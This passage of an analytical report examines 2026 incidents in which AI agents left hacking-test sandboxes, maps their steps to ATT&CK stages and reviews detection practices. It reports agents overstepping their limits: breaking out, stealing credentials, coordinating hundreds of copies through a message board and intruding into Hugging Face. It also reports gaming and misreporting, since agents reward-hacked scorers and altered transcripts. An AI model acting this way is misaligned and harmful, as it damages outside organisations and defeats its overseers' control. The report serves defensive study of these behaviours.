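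Codex and one version of ARTEMIS used the same model, so the software around a model can determine how far an agent gets. This makes it harder to say at which stage a model stalls. AISI uses fairly simple agent software on its ranges, and the same models might get further with better software.

The comparison is dated because it tested models from 2025. It also measured how well participants found and exploited weaknesses, whereas an intruder has to combine weaknesses into a route to a goal. University staff knew about the test and monitored the network for problems, but nobody tried to remove the participants from it. Lin and colleagues therefore provide good evidence about discovery and exploitation on a real network, but little about stealth or persistence.

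### Asked to get out, and not asked

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The computer was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The model used a chain of exploits to gain broad internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked, apparently to demonstrate its success.

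The escape in this test is evidence that the model can escape a sandbox. Only the posting is evidence of what it does unasked, and a single episode is not enough to show how common such behaviour is.

A case that OpenAI reported in 2024 is closer to the incidents of 2026. OpenAI said its model o1 had found a misconfigured control interface on the host of a hacking test. Marchand and colleagues recount that the model scanned the network (discovery) and used the interface to start containers and read protected files. Its task was to capture a flag, and leaving its container was a way to do so that the test's designers had not intended.

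METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains the broadest collection of unrequested behaviour. METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with its own tests, to assess whether agents the companies used internally could start running without their company's knowledge or permission. The assessment ended on March 16, about two months before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other in the package repository.

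In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection it continues to update, METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Examples of overreach include breaking out of a sandbox and using an exploit to reach the internet. The collection has 25 incidents that involve both overreach and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in the 25 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

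These counts do not measure how often agents overreach, because they depend on what people noticed and chose to report. METR drew the incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and cheating in its own tests. The incidents are more informative about the pattern of behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

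METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small unauthorised operation of this kind, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it against a determined effort to shut it down. It found agents notably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at engineering work whose results are easy to check. The weakness at stealth fits the low evasion scores on Irregular's tests. METR also expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

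AISI has seen similar behaviour in its own hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one study used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. Most such cheating need not involve leaving a sandbox, but it shows that an agent told to attack one target in one way may not keep to that target or method.

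Agents also take unrequested actions that do not involve hacking. Rashidi cites a study in which coding agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. A test that counts only successful attacks would miss these actions, although they show the same tendency to go beyond what the user asked.

In the university trial, by contrast, no agent left its permitted scope. The researchers watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any time. The agents also had thousands of machines to search and could earn credit for any weakness they found, so they had less reason to leave that scope than an agent that can't capture the one flag it was assigned.

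## Which stages recur across the cases, and in what order?

Four of ATT&CK's 15 stages appear in all the best-documented cases: resource development, execution, credential access and discovery. In the table, the OpenAI column covers what agents did to OpenAI's own network from May to July 2026. The Hugging Face column covers the same operation's intrusion into Hugging Face, including the base at Modal. The Anthropic column combines four separate incidents, and the AISI column combines ten runs of the institute's July test.

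A stage is "reached" if at least one agent achieved the stage's aim, and "attempted" if agents tried but aren't known to have succeeded. It is "absent" if agents didn't need it or investigators found no sign of it, and "not reported" if the published accounts don't describe it.

| Stage | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Absent | Reached | Reached | Reached |
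| Resource development | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Initial access | Absent | Reached | Reached | Attempted |
| Execution | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Persistence | Reached | Reached | Reached | Attempted |
| Privilege escalation | Reached | Reached | Reached | Not reported |
| Stealth | Attempted | Reached | Absent | Attempted |
| Defense impairment | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
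| Credential access | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Discovery | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Lateral movement | Reached | Reached | Reached | Absent |
| Collection | Not reported | Reached | Reached | Not reported |
| Command and control | Reached | Reached | Reached | Not reported |
| Exfiltration | Reached | Reached | Reached | Not reported |
| Impact | Reached | Attempted | Reached | Absent |

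A few of these marks are debatable. AISI's agent got its code to run only in an isolated container that a suspicious user had set up, which counts as execution but hardly as entry into anyone's network. The tampered container image at OpenAI would fall under initial access in ATT&CK, but those agents were already in the network and wanted to run commands on a test target. Stealth is marked "attempted" for OpenAI because it is disputed whether the altered transcripts fooled any monitor. At Hugging Face, the mark for impact is based on attempted changes that the cloud's permission rules blocked.

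Exfiltration is marked for OpenAI because the company reported that agents copied the package repository's signing key to an outside site. Data therefore left OpenAI's network as well as Hugging Face's.

### The stages that recur

Credential access seems to be the most consistent stage. It is the only one that clearly appears in each of Anthropic's four incidents, and in most of the cases agents found the credentials exposed in a public dataset, a debugging page or a file on a server. Discovery is almost as common, which is unsurprising because an agent that cannot finish its task inside the sandbox has few options other than exploring its environment.

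Privilege escalation recurs less consistently than the table suggests. It appears in the Anthropic column only because of the January incident, where a password in a file gave the agent administrator rights, and AISI's accounts do not mention it. An agent needs more rights only when its current ones are too limited for what it is trying to do. OpenAI's agents had to escalate repeatedly because they kept running into restricted containers, but Claude Opus 4.7 needed no further rights because the credentials it took already gave it access to a company's database.

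Human intruders go through these same three stages, and the security company Elastic treats the Hugging Face intrusion as a conventional one. Elastic assigns it six tactics: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, credential access, lateral movement, and command and control. All six are marked "reached" in the Hugging Face column, but so are seven others. Elastic's list omits persistence, exfiltration, and discovery, although one of the techniques it names is a discovery technique. The company was matching public reports to detection rules it already sells, which gave it a reason to concentrate on familiar steps. Its mapping is good evidence that the intrusion included the usual stages, but weaker evidence that it included only those.

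Nobody has reported defense impairment in any of the four columns, whereas the invented intruder at the furniture importer turned off the logging as a matter of course. On July 19, agents at OpenAI became administrators of a cluster and gained tokens for the company's secrets management service, but no account describes them switching off monitoring. Similarly, no agent effectively disabled a monitor in METR's 25 incidents of overreach and deception.

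### Entry comes once per organisation

Initial access seems to come out of order in these cases. The agents did not need it in OpenAI's network because OpenAI had put them there. They needed it later to enter other people's systems, which they did twice, at the test application hosted on Modal and at Hugging Face. By then they had gone through discovery, privilege escalation, persistence and lateral movement inside OpenAI.

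Anthropic's agents also entered outside organisations late, two of them only after more than a thousand actions. In most of these incidents, an agent went from an open sandbox into one outside organisation, so initial access came once rather than twice. Initial access is better described as coming once for each organisation an agent enters, not counting the one that runs the agent.

Human intrusions can follow this pattern too. An intruder who breaks into a supplier to reach its customer has to gain access twice, with a complete set of stages in between. Unlike that intruder, agents have a head start in the first network.

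### Ordinary and unusual persistence

Agents reached persistence in three columns, mostly by methods familiar to incident responders. They created administrator accounts at OpenAI, set up containers at Hugging Face that came back after deletion, and in Anthropic's January incident changed a system's settings to make the system easier to enter.

The unusual forms all come from OpenAI's agents. One is the stolen signing key, which let agents of a different model make themselves administrators six days later. Another is a loader on the agents' own side of the operation. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents installed it on July 13 and that it set itself up again in every new sandbox. Intelliway also counts 181 enrolments in Hugging Face's VPN over the whole campaign, each under a random machine name and a new address. This supports Hatagale's reading of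 that number over noze's.

In ATT&CK, persistence means keeping access to the victim's systems, but these agents could also lose the environment they worked from. In a passage that skybrian quotes, Hugging Face says that each short-lived environment started from scratch, and that the agent rebuilt its tools and recovered its channels each time. Re-enrolling in the VPN restored both the agent's tools and its access to the victim.

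The claim that agents persist in unusual ways holds for one of the six operations in the table. That operation had hundreds of short-lived sandboxes and a shared place to leave things, while Anthropic's agents had neither.

### Each path in sequence, many paths at once

Hugging Face and OpenAI seem to disagree about the order of events. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says that once the agent had a foothold, it followed "a standard escalation shape". It looked around, loaded a small program, set up command and control, then moved into the cluster, the cloud accounts, the internal network and the source code. OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated operations "proceed linearly".

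The evening of July 11 shows what Hugging Face means. All times are in UTC, and they come from several reconstructions.

| Time | Step | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 16:07 | First command on a production worker | Execution |
| 19:53 | Root on the host machine | Privilege escalation |
| 20:23 | Read one stored secret holding 136 production keys | Credential access |
| 21:23 | Connected the compromised machine to the VPN | Lateral movement |
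| 22:43 | Used a shared credential with administrator rights across clusters | Lateral movement |

Much of this order was unavoidable because some steps depended on earlier ones. Agents first had to be able to run commands inside the cluster, where they got the key they needed to join the VPN. They got source code later still, because they could reach the repositories only from the internal network. A human intruder in the same place would have faced the same restrictions in the same order.

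OpenAI describes other agents working on several different routes at the same time. One took a leaked production credential from the message board and used a public screenshot service to obtain keys to Hugging Face's cloud storage, without running any code on Hugging Face's machines. Another read results that compromised workers had uploaded to a public dataset, without contacting the workers. By Intelliway's timeline, agents tried to reach databases with cloud credentials from 06:50 to 14:31 on July 12, and the last part of the route that led to the source code began only at 23:08.

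The two statements are therefore compatible. Along any one route, each stage needed what the previous stage supplied, but about 1,200 agents had used the message board by July 13 and many routes were open at once. An agent could also start partway along a route. On July 12 some agents copied stored secrets out of Hugging Face's clusters to public places, and agents in separate test runs later downloaded and decrypted them. The second group's records alone would show an intruder with production secrets, but not how it got in.

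Extra agents probably shorten the search within a stage but do little about one stage's dependence on another. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's threat research group Talos, notes that how much a group of agents gains depends on how easily the task divides. It quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that four agents that finish in half the time cost twice as much as one. Searching for a weakness divides easily because each agent can try a different idea, but waiting for a key that only one locked machine contains does not.

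Summaries also make intrusions look tidier than they were. Hugging Face's first disclosure gave the textbook order, in which the agent ran code before it stole credentials, but its later reconstruction partly reversed this. The daily headings in noze's digest are in an even stranger order, with command and control on July 9, reconnaissance on July 10, and persistence on the last day, partly because they mix the base at Modal with the intrusion itself. In the passage skybrian quotes, Hugging Face wrote that it had not been dealing with "a clean sequence of attacker actions", since the agent kept testing routes that failed and going back to earlier leads.

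OpenAI bases its warning on a single operation, though a large one. Anthropic found no sign that its agents coordinated with others, and each of its incidents appears to involve one agent following one route, with detours. At AISI, later runs found and used accounts that an earlier run had left behind. This partly resembles the OpenAI pattern, but on a much smaller scale.

### Next to the speed of human intruders

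Security firms publish two figures that allow a rough comparison with human intruders. Breakout time is the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to another machine. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2025) put the average at 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2024, down from 62 minutes the year before. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is inside before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends* (2025) put the median at 11 days for 2024. Both figures are now almost two years old, and breakout time may have fallen further since.

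By the first measure, the agents at Hugging Face were slow. They took 3 hours and 46 minutes from their first command to get root on the host, and spread to other machines only after that. They first used the credential that opened several clusters more than six and a half hours after the first command. Counting from the leak of production credentials that morning would make the interval longer. The comparison is imperfect because the average covers many criminal intrusions, and many of those criminals enter ordinary office networks with tools they have used before, while this was one attack on a cluster of containers. Still, the figures don't support the idea that agents get through every stage faster than people.

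Times to detection vary much more.

| Case | Unauthorised activity began | Someone recognised it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's repository, first takeover | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days |
| OpenAI, second escape | July 8 | July 19 | 11 days |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Probably July 13 | About 2 days |
| AISI | July 25 at the earliest | July 28 | At most about 3 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

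OpenAI's two intervals are close to the human median, although an alert went off one day into the first takeover and staff let the test continue. Hugging Face's date is inferred from its disclosure on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. AISI noticed because of "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's seven months measure how long the developer took to find out, not dwell time in the usual sense, because the agent stopped when its session ended and nobody was inside the victim's system for the rest of that period.

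### When people direct the AI

In a growing number of cases, a person picks the victim and an AI model does much of the work. These cases fall between a human intrusion and one an agent carries out unasked, so they help test whether the recurring stages come from something peculiar to escaping agents. If they do, the stages should be less prominent when a criminal or a spy is in charge.

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for reconnaissance and intrusion against about 30 targets. AgentLair (2026), which promotes monitoring for agents, reports that the AI did 80 percent of the work and that people spent twenty minutes on each campaign. By Anthropic's account, people still approved the step from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to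 move further in, and the choice of what data to take.

Those approvals came between stages. The agents that left OpenAI's sandboxes made the same transitions without waiting for anyone's approval. The two kinds of case differ more in this than in which stages they include.

*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry, describes how a single operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks, and argues that a breach of this size used to take a team. One person with AI help can evidently run several intrusions at once, as happened on a larger scale at Hugging Face.

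Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers more recent cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. It argues that attackers working faster and more broadly along the whole kill chain are a greater danger than AI-written exploits. Saxton's *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (2026) takes the three-hour figure in its title from that report. The agents at Hugging Face took slightly longer to get from their first command to root, though the starting points differ. Saxton also describes an espionage operation in the report that targeted more than 20 organisations between March and August.

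Attackers have begun to use agents as regular tools. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which intruders deployed autonomous agents with standard tools, and classified the activity as reconnaissance, credential harvesting, privilege escalation and lateral movement. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar frameworks, which were designed for authorised security testing. According to Fetterman, such frameworks can run many agents together and mostly use their own infrastructure instead of the public websites that OpenAI's agents relied on.

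The stages are much the same whether a human or an AI agent carries out the intrusion. This suggests that they come from how networks are built, with credentials and permissions controlling access to each system, rather than from anything specific to escaped agents.

To find out how well the security community's existing frameworks hold up, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Davison, 2026, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*). The sample is far larger than any set of escapes, but someone may use an account for only one stage of an intrusion, such as writing malicious code, and do the rest by other means. A count of accounts therefore shows where people ask for help, not how far their attacks get.

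### A small and uneven sample

The table covers six incidents. Five more cases at Irregular's other customers (one from OpenAI, one from Meta and three from Google) bring the total to 11, but the accounts of them are too brief to fill a column. The true number is probably higher. Fetterman describes unauthorised activity by OpenAI's models that began in June and continued for several months, well past the intrusion at Hugging Face. METR had documented 44 incidents by the time The Decoder covered METR's call for independent investigations, but these include cases where AI faked results or disregarded users' intentions, as well as breakouts.

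The columns are also not independent. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe two halves of one operation. Mythos 5 caused one of Anthropic's incidents and most of the trouble at AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the OpenAI, Hugging Face and AISI cases. Agreement between columns may partly reflect how a few models tend to behave.

All six incidents also came from hacking tests. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, objects, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." An agent told to break into a machine was likely to look for credentials and more rights once it was outside, so these cases cannot show which stages an agent with an ordinary office task would go through. AISI also asks for caution because its own design choices for the test contributed to what happened. OpenAI's runs in May are a partial exception. Agents filling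 in spreadsheets or looking for a missing file got as far as discovery, credential access and an unauthorised internet connection, but the published record shows no attack on another company's internal systems.

Disclosure probably biases the table in both directions. An agent that looks around, finds nothing and gives up leaves little to notice, so the known cases over-represent agents that got far. Companies also choose what to publish, which can hide whole cases or individual stages. Google confirmed its three intrusions only in September. Anthropic's first report left out a deleted user account, and that omission would have changed one cell from "reached" to "not reported". Hugging Face published a reconstruction of more than 17,000 actions and has 13 stages marked "reached". AISI has five, and an equally detailed log of its agents' work might well add more.

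## Where do agents behave differently from human intruders?

Agents go through much the same stages as human intruders, but they differ in why they break in, how they work together and what they do when something fails. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because Wijk and colleagues could read what those agents wrote as they worked. Investigators of human intrusions rarely have a comparable record.

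GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, did most of the analysis because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. The researchers found that it made errors and uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They warn that its summaries may make the agents look better coordinated, or less deceptive, than they were. The researchers' percentages are therefore rough estimates.

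### A passing score as the motive

Human intruders mostly want money or secrets, while OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, an article from the security firm Sophos, McKerchar compares them to a student who steals the teacher's answer key, which matches Hugging Face's theory that the agents were after the solutions. Findings by Wijk and colleagues suggest instead that the agents already had the solutions and broke in to learn how cheating would be detected.

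The agents could soon produce their flags without exploiting anything. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured through the assigned flaw. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They broke into Hugging Face mainly because of this mistaken belief.

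The researchers' AI analysis covered 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of July 11, when most joined, and recorded every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
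| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail. The two motives also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both the solution and how the scorer judged that attempt. Hugging Face's theory was therefore more incomplete than wrong.

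Files that the agents left in public fit both motives. According to HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), the agents copied the remains of an earlier security test from Hugging Face, including an AI agent's strategy notes and the feedback a checking program gave it. One of their tools searched a whole cluster for the names of the benchmark and the group that publishes its grading service.

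Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's machines hoped to find something new in other agents' logs, even if all those agents had failed. The group's tools were correspondingly broad, searching stored disk backups and the full inventory of a cloud account. HiddenLayer found nothing in the tools to distinguish this operation from one with much wider aims.

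When a person directs the agents, the motive is the usual human one. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, describes a ransomware attacker who used AI agents to break into a company's network. Unit 42 counted more than 50 ATT&CK techniques in that intrusion. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage also chose its own targets, and Anthropic says the group succeeded against a few of them. The unusual motive in the OpenAI case therefore came from the test and from how OpenAI had trained the models, rather than from a general property of AI agents.

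### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever answered correctly in OpenAI's evaluations. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw that the agent must use does not let anyone take control of the program, which can be hard to tell in advance. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, compared with OpenAI's 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer accepted flags that agents had captured in other ways, which would make some impossible tasks look solved.

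A criminal who cannot get into one company can usually try an easier one, but an agent cannot switch to another task. An agent with an impossible task usually kept looking for another way to pass, much as an employee with an impossible sales target may start to falsify the figures. It might try to download a different version of the program or search for instructions, and both led it to the package repository, where it could find the other agents.

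Training had also taught the models that they could earn a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that reward hacking became more common during the training runs that led to the July incident. In most cases, an agent found the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. Some agents went further. One had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it used a weakness in the set-up to reach the library, copied it into its answer and earned the reward.

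Another agent had to publish a post with a specific time on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had overly broad permissions, with full rights over the computer. It used these to gain the same rights itself (privilege escalation) and changed the time. It also earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one training run. The July agents had therefore probably learned that searching the surrounding system can work when the intended tools don't.

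### Hundreds of agents on a common project

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack took part.

The agents divided the work. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, this successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on, and nine of 30 agents in a random sample had at some point done work that traced back to the successor. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and gave each participant a specific part.

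The agents also invented rules for sharing resources. An agent could "own" a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was silent, so another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then replaced the file with a copy. The owner later thanked that agent. In another, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

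On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents signed a total of 429 messages, under 1% of all messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Many of OpenAI's agents helped others at the expense of their own tasks. Organised criminals also divide up their work, but they expect a share of the proceeds. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers, when they would no longer be running and able to use it. Others ran experiments that might crash their own environment. One agent volunteered for such a test and promised to report back, but it never did, and its transcript ends just after the experiment.

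One agent still had a very large budget when others pressed it to give that budget up for an experiment. It hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers likewise thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. But the agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer withdrew from its own experiment because the risk to its score was too high.

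Wijk and colleagues believe OpenAI's agents achieved things as a group that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with far more time. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released as an experiment in 1988 and that spread much further than he had planned. The worm also existed in many copies at once, but they all followed the same instructions, while OpenAI's agents assigned each other different jobs and built on each other's discoveries.

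OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training. It teaches its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other channels. Agents on the board may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions, in which case their cooperation was partly obedience.

### Failure costs an agent little

OpenAI describes its research model as highly persistent, meaning that it does not give up, which is unrelated to persistence as a stage of an intrusion. Agents rarely abandoned an ExploitGym task, and they could be more likely to use the board or join the attack when the task was harder and when they reasoned more. These two effects are hard to separate, because an agent that cannot finish a difficult task keeps reasoning, and the longer it runs, the more likely it is to come across the board.

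Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* argues that the agents' persistence mattered more than the previously unknown software flaws. Skilled human intruders have limited time, so an hour wasted on one target cannot be spent on another. The agents lost almost nothing when an attempt failed and could start the next at once. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. But most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered led nowhere, which supports the main point.

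Those actions averaged one every 22 seconds, day and night, for four and a half days. No person could keep that up, but the rate is not very high for several hundred agents working at once. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, reports that the timeline OpenAI presented at the Black Hat conference showed that the attack was not extremely fast.

The files HiddenLayer recovered cover less than nine hours. In that time, the agents gained root in three separate ways, searched the cluster for secrets and ran four command-and-control programs. HiddenLayer estimates that a human team would have spread this work over weeks or months. Unit 42 estimates that the agents' work in its ransomware case would have taken human operators about two weeks.

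Both views can be right, because the agents saved time mainly by working in parallel and without breaks, while their individual steps were often slower than a practised criminal's. HiddenLayer's estimate also assumes a team that lies dormant between phases. Human intruders often wait to avoid being noticed, and part of the difference in speed arises because these agents made little effort to stay hidden.

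The agents also reacted differently from human intruders when Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. One agent decided that a service it had been using was probably overloaded, and waited for it to recover. Another found that a stolen credential had stopped working and considered making a new one. A person in the same position would probably have suspected that the victim had noticed the intrusion.

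### Repetition, crude tools and poor secrecy

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists behavioural signs of an AI-driven attack in its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (July 2026). They are parallel execution, repeated actions, "hallucinated log artifacts" (apparently traces of things the agent made up) and attack paths that a human would not take. Hugging Face had earlier reported many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.

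There is strong evidence that the agents repeated work. HiddenLayer found that they had built the same method of logging in to the cluster at least three times instead of reusing it. They ran one exploit against six copies of the same program within six minutes and got identical results. They guessed file names one after another when a single request would have listed them all. At one point, four of their processes were running on the same machine, and an agent stopped its own process and started a new one instead of stopping the duplicates.

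HiddenLayer concluded in July that the actor was highly capable but had a limited memory and no coherent strategy. Wijk and colleagues had not yet reported how many agents took part, but HiddenLayer did list several models working in parallel as one possible cause. That now looks like a large part of the explanation. Much of what looks like one intruder forgetting its work was probably many agents, each doing for the first time what another had just done. A human team without shared notes would also repeat work, but no human team has hundreds of members who start from nothing.

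The same explanation may apply to what Hugging Face called "decoy activity" in its first disclosure. Wijk and colleagues describe a great deal of failed and duplicated work but report no deliberate decoys, so Hugging Face may have mistaken this work for an attempt to distract defenders.

Invented facts are harder to document. In the clearest example on the message board, one agent claimed that the agents' containers, which sometimes restarted without warning, did so on a regular schedule. It predicted the next restart and told others to prepare for it. The prediction was wrong, and other agents soon said so. People also see patterns in too little data, so this behavior does not distinguish agents from humans very well, except perhaps in how confidently and how often agents do it.

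The agents' skill varied widely within a single day. They produced correct, well-built encryption, but also an eight-line credential-stealing program with almost no error handling. Analysts usually judge an intruder by the best tool they find, and HiddenLayer warns that this no longer works. Inexperienced human intruders who borrow an expert's tools also leave a mix of strong and weak tools, but the agents made all of theirs themselves.

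The agents were just as uneven about secrecy. They encrypted the secrets they stole but usually not their routine status messages, and HiddenLayer got most of the internal names in its report from those messages. They also posted working credentials in public, including one for a cloud account that stayed valid for several hours.

When the agents tried to conceal something, it was mainly from the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents aimed to hide from people.

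### Knowing that it was out of bounds

Claude models that attacked real companies in Anthropic's tests often persuaded themselves that the targets were part of the exercise, while OpenAI's agents generally did not. In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents frequently stated that the attack was outside the task, and found none that had concluded it was allowed. One agent wrote that it was going beyond the intended scope and then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

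A few agents held back from some or all of the attack. One recognised another agent's datasets as malicious and took no part. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either on ethical grounds, but continued to use other stolen credentials.

In a third case, an agent with access to someone's email account considered emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected to the email had earlier found the first way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers. Presumably its training had dealt with deceiving people more clearly than with attacking machines during a hacking test.

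The researchers searched all their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report because no user was present in the conversation, and they did not look for another way. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the board were in charge.

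The agents' behaviour resembles misconduct in an organisation more than a break-in by a gang. Employees who see colleagues break the rules often join in or keep quiet, especially if they don't know whom to tell. But in a group of 700 people, at least one would very likely have told someone, whereas most of the agents were copies of the same model and tended to have the same blind spots.

### The models or the test

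OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. WeLiveSecurity holds people responsible for failing to control the agents.

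After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software from OpenAI's commercial products and their standing instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. This is good evidence that the set-up matters, but OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so it is unclear which of them helped. It is also unclear how well the result would hold for an agent that has worked for days and then finds hundreds of other agents that have already gone out of bounds.

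The set-up does not fully explain the agents' behavior. Switching off a filter removes an obstacle but doesn't give an agent a reason to attack anyone, and under each task's instructions only the specified flaw would count. OpenAI had trained the research model to work for long periods and with other agents, and training had also rewarded some cheating. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not prove that the research model was more likely to attack, because the published accounts do not include how many agents OpenAI started with each model.

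Cooperation seems to need both a shared place to write, which the set-up provides, and a readiness to use it, which OpenAI's models had learned. Anthropic's agents also had hacking tasks that they could not finish as intended and broke into real systems, but they worked alone and had no message board. OpenAI's agents on ordinary research tasks, with no hacking, turned a German wiki into a place to exchange answers. Much of the repetition probably came from the set-up, because OpenAI ran many agents side by side and their containers sometimes restarted and lost recent work.

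The agents had no obvious way to report what they saw to humans, and they showed almost no interest in finding one. Either could explain their silence. A developer could test this fairly easily by giving agents a clearly marked way to report a problem and counting how many use it.

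## Which detection practices carry over?

Most of the signals that reveal a human intruder also appear when the intruder is an agent. An ordinary security tool detected OpenAI's agents about a day after they first took over the package repository, and two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Deciding what the signals meant and who should act on them was harder than detecting them.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

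OpenAI describes four occasions on which its staff or tools noticed the agents inside its own network.

| Date | What they noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for services on other machines (discovery) | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
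| July 5 | After an outage, responders found an unauthorised account and added plugins (persistence) | Took the repository offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls linked to the repository | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

On June 27, the responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the repository both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. In a hacking test, a scan can look like part of the job, and tracing an alert to a known test usually ends the investigation. Companies that hire people to attack their own systems have the same problem, so they agree in advance which systems the testers may touch. OpenAI's research network was not a target in ExploitGym, so the link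 to the test should have worried the responders more.

Responders had identified the message board eight days before the rebuild, but their findings apparently did not reach the leaders responsible for detection and response. OpenAI says that during the rebuild, these leaders did not know about the board or see why contact between agents mattered. They therefore treated the problem as one compromised server and did not prepare for agents that would look for another way out.

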